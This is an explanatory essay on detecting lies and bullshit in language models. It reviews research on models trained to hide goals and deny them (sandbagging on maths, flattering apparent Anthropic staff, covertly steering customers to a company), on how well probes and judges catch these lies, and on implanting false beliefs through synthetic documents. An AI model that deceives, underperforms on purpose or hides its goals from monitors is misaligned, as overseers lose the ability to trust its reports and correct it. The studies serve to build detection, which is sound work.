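Cooney and colleagues trained seven kinds of model from each of two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. One combination didn't lie consistently enough to use, which left 13 models. One kind believes that the user is a woman, and another that the user is a man. A third deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. The others invent citations, promote themselves, flatter people who seem to work at Anthropic, or dodge requests that might lead to animal suffering. Each model refers openly to its secret in its chain of thought but denies it in its answers.

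For example, a user asks a model of the first kind to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. The model reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When the user asks whether it believes she is male or female, it reasons that it knows she is female but should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information about her gender.

The researchers discarded any answer whose chain of thought didn't clearly show the belief. But training had covered the reasoning as well as the answers, so a model might have learned to recite both. They therefore gave the gender and maths models new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it, such as a maths problem disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. The gender models relied on the trained belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. The maths models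 reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new questions. By comparison, an earlier model that other researchers had trained to treat the user as female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. The researchers report such tests only for the gender and maths models, so the evidence for the other four kinds of model is mainly the chain of thought.

The new tasks suit a dispositionalist because they test for the tendencies that go with believing that the user is a woman. The chain of thought is also relevant to the guidance requirement. When a model writes that it knows the answer and should deny it, and then does so, the belief appears as a step towards the false statement. This is strong evidence of a lie rather than bullshit, provided that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

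Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- A chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning and the answer and scores how likely it is that the model lied.
- The Apollo probe reads activations during the answer. It learned from activations recorded while the model completed factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations at the point where the model replies to the question "did you lie?".
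- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the statement and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards "yes" or "no". It comes from Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*.

Cooney and colleagues first tried the detectors on 31 models prompted to lie about trivia through instructions, pressure or role-play. They tested each model only on questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that some of the role-play prompts may have changed what the models believed, so they treat this test mainly as a way to compare detectors.

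The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The figures are medians, except for the judge's score on prompted lies, which is the range for the two Qwen models.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
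| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The judge had an advantage because it could read the chain of thought, and the researchers kept only lies whose chain of thought revealed the model's belief.

The probes' scores somewhat understate how well they separated lies from honest answers. For each detector that doesn't read the reasoning, the researchers chose a threshold at which it flagged 1% of ordinary answers, and this threshold suited the trained models badly. For both probes, the probability that a lie scored higher than an honest answer was 0.75, where 0.5 is again chance. The Apollo probe's creators had earlier reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73%.

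To test whether training had caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues told an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training had made the lies harder for it to detect. The researchers conclude that such detectors might contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

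### Giving a model a false belief

One way to know what a model believes is to implant the belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared three methods: stating the fact in a prompt, editing the parts of the network that link a subject to a fact, and training the model on thousands of invented documents that treated the fact as true.

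The researchers measured how deeply the model believed the fact in three ways. They tested generality, which is whether the model uses the fact where nobody has mentioned it, such as when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested robustness, which is whether it keeps to the fact when someone argues against it or tells it that its training included something false. They also used probes to check whether the network represented the fact as it represents real knowledge. A dispositionalist would accept the first two as tests of belief. A representationalist would be most interested in the third, although generality also shows that the model uses what it has stored.

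The documents usually produced a belief that passed all three tests, as long as the fact was plausible. Edits to the network mostly failed. When the fact was given in a prompt, the model used it in its work and ordinary truth probes classified it as true, but the model often abandoned it under challenge. A probe can therefore indicate that a model believes a prompted fact when its behaviour suggests that it was only pretending to believe it.

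Even after training on documents that stated absurd claims, models did not consistently treat the claims as true. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel could call this in-between belief, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the model has stored two contradictory beliefs.

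In a stricter test on a smaller Llama, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes succeeded on all but the most plausible falsehoods. This doesn't mean that the model disbelieved the less plausible ones, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up a trace of that wording.

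Implanted facts could also provide the honest errors needed to test lie detectors. A model that sincerely recommends 450°F is wrong but not lying, so a good lie detector should not flag it. A detector that does is responding to the falsehood of the statement or to some trace of the training.

### Three grounds for ascribing a belief

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes are false. Their definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and they note that a knowing falsehood can happen to be true, as Ibbieta's was. They ascribe a belief to a model if any of three conditions holds.

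| Ground for the belief | Example in the shop | Closest theory | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation contains clear evidence for it | The table lists the phone as lacking 5G | Interpretationism, which attributes relevant truths that a system has had the chance to learn | The assistant may have misread the entry or never consulted it |
| The model expresses it once researchers remove a pressure to say otherwise | The assistant says "no" to the stock clerk | Dispositionalism | The assistant may believe something different when it talks to buyers |
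| The model did well in training that required it to take the claim as true | The assistant learned the shop's catalogue during training | Representationalism, if this means storing the claim | A reflex may do equally well in training |

None of the conditions requires the belief to influence the statement. Under the first condition, every false "yes" from the trained shop assistant counts as a knowing falsehood if the table entry is "no", whether the assistant lied, ignored the entry or misread it.

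Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a falsehood that a reader could recognise from the text or from common knowledge. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that can't be recognised this way, such as a denial that is a lie from one model and honest from another. The probes, some of which combine information from many layers and tokens, worked well on most of these. On the models from Cooney and colleagues, they did considerably better overall than the Did-You-Lie probe, though the two studies differ in several other ways. Asking the model whether it answered truthfully, and measuring how strongly it leans towards "no", is much simpler and did about as well on the models with hidden goals.

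Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with customers on the free plan. Their probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free customers. The researchers suggest that the persona that talks to free customers may "believe" it has no such goal. If so, the same statement from the same network can be a lie under one persona and honest under another, which is why the bearer requirement matters.

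The same circularity arises with the model that does badly at maths. The probe scored 0.63 on its denials, little better than chance, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe, when asked, that it underperforms. In support, they report that a second method of reading activations also did worst on this model. The probe's score rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model underperforming. But this kind of model had done best on the new tasks set by Cooney and colleagues, and its chain of thought mentioned the secret before each denial that counted as a lie. The test removed that reasoning before applying the probe, so the belief may have disappeared with it. The missing reasoning can't fully explain the low score, though, because the probe scored only 0.70 in a version of the test that kept it. Two sensible ways of checking the belief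 therefore conflict, and either the probe or the label could be wrong.

### True statements that mislead

A detector of knowing falsehoods should not flag true statements, even misleading ones. In a well-known American perjury case, a lawyer asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. His answer was true, but it wrongly suggested that he had never had personal accounts in Switzerland.

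In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested whether language models can mislead without lying and whether truth probes detect it. He wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that wasn't false. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. He told three small models to mislead without lying and gave them two examples. Gemma chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama 67 times and Mistral only 22 times.

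He then ran all the answers through the models and applied truth probes. The probes flagged 79% to 84% of the lies, but only 47% to 57% of the misleading answers. When he trained and tested the probes on short dialogues instead of single sentences, they flagged 64% to 83% of the misleading answers and fewer of the honest ones.

Strictly, a truth probe that flags a true sentence has made a mistake. The improvement therefore suggests that the dialogue probes were detecting something besides falsehood, perhaps that the answer didn't fit the question. Berger acknowledges that the models may have been role-playing or choosing by reflex. He proposes probing for a model's representation of what its listener believes, which would be closer to what deception involves.

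Smith and colleagues suggested that a detector of knowing falsehoods could catch every strategic deceiver if someone asked the deceiver enough follow-up questions. The lawyer could have asked Bronston about his personal accounts, and Bronston would have had to lie or admit the truth. Follow-up questions would help less with bullshit, because a bullshitter may have no belief to uncover. Bullshit can also be true, in which case a truth probe may not flag it.

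### The comparison that is missing

None of these tests includes bullshit as a separate class. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish lies from honest mistakes and from imitative falsehoods, in which a model repeats errors from its training text, but they have no category for indifference to the truth. Cooney and colleagues try to exclude reflexes, and Hollinsworth and colleagues test only whether a statement is a knowing falsehood. Liang and colleagues do measure indifference, but their index describes a set of answers and can't classify a single answer.

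Some answers that researchers label as lies may be bullshit. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models questions neutrally, then put the models under pressure in 12 settings and treated contradictions as possible lies. When another model reviewed the labels, about a quarter changed. Detectors trained on half the kinds of lie scored 0.95 on those kinds but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest (0.5 is chance).

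In one setting, examples in the prompt taught the model to choose whichever answer had a star beside it. When the starred answer was that a graph is the best way to record data about fish, the model chose it and justified the choice without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled such explanations as lies, but they suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. In that case, the model would be giving a plausible account of its reasoning without regard to whether it was true, much as Claude did when it claimed to have calculated a cosine, and would not be concealing anything. The researchers did not examine the models' internals to check.

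A test that included bullshit would need several versions of a model that say the same thing for different reasons. In the shop example, each version would tell the buyer that the phone has 5G.

| Assistant | What researchers would give it | How they would check |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | A table entry of "no 5G" and a reason to conceal it | It writes "no 5G" on the warehouse form, and it hides the specification sheet only when the entry is "no" |
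| Bullshitter with an idle belief | The same entry and a trained habit of saying "yes" | It writes "no 5G" on the form, but its sales talk is the same whatever the entry |
| Bullshitter with no belief | A blank entry and the same habit | Its answers on the form change with the wording |
| Sincere but mistaken | An implanted belief that the phone has 5G | It writes "5G" on the form and says so even when this loses the sale |
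| Sincere and correct | A table entry of "5G" | The same checks, with a phone that does have 5G |

The detector should be given only the buyer's question and the "yes", so that differences in the rest of the sales talk can't affect its result. If it flags the liar and the assistant with the idle belief equally often, it is detecting a conflict between belief and statement. If it also flags the assistant with the blank entry, it may be detecting that the answer has no support. Only a detector that distinguishes the liar from the assistant with the idle belief would be responding to whether the belief guided the answer.

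Researchers would still have to show that a belief has no effect on what an assistant says. A dispositionalist might be satisfied if edits to the table didn't change the sales talk, while a representationalist would also want the edits to reverse the assistant's representation of the phone. Either experiment could miss a small effect, so measuring how much the belief affects each assistant's answers might be better than dividing the assistants into liars and bullshitters in advance.
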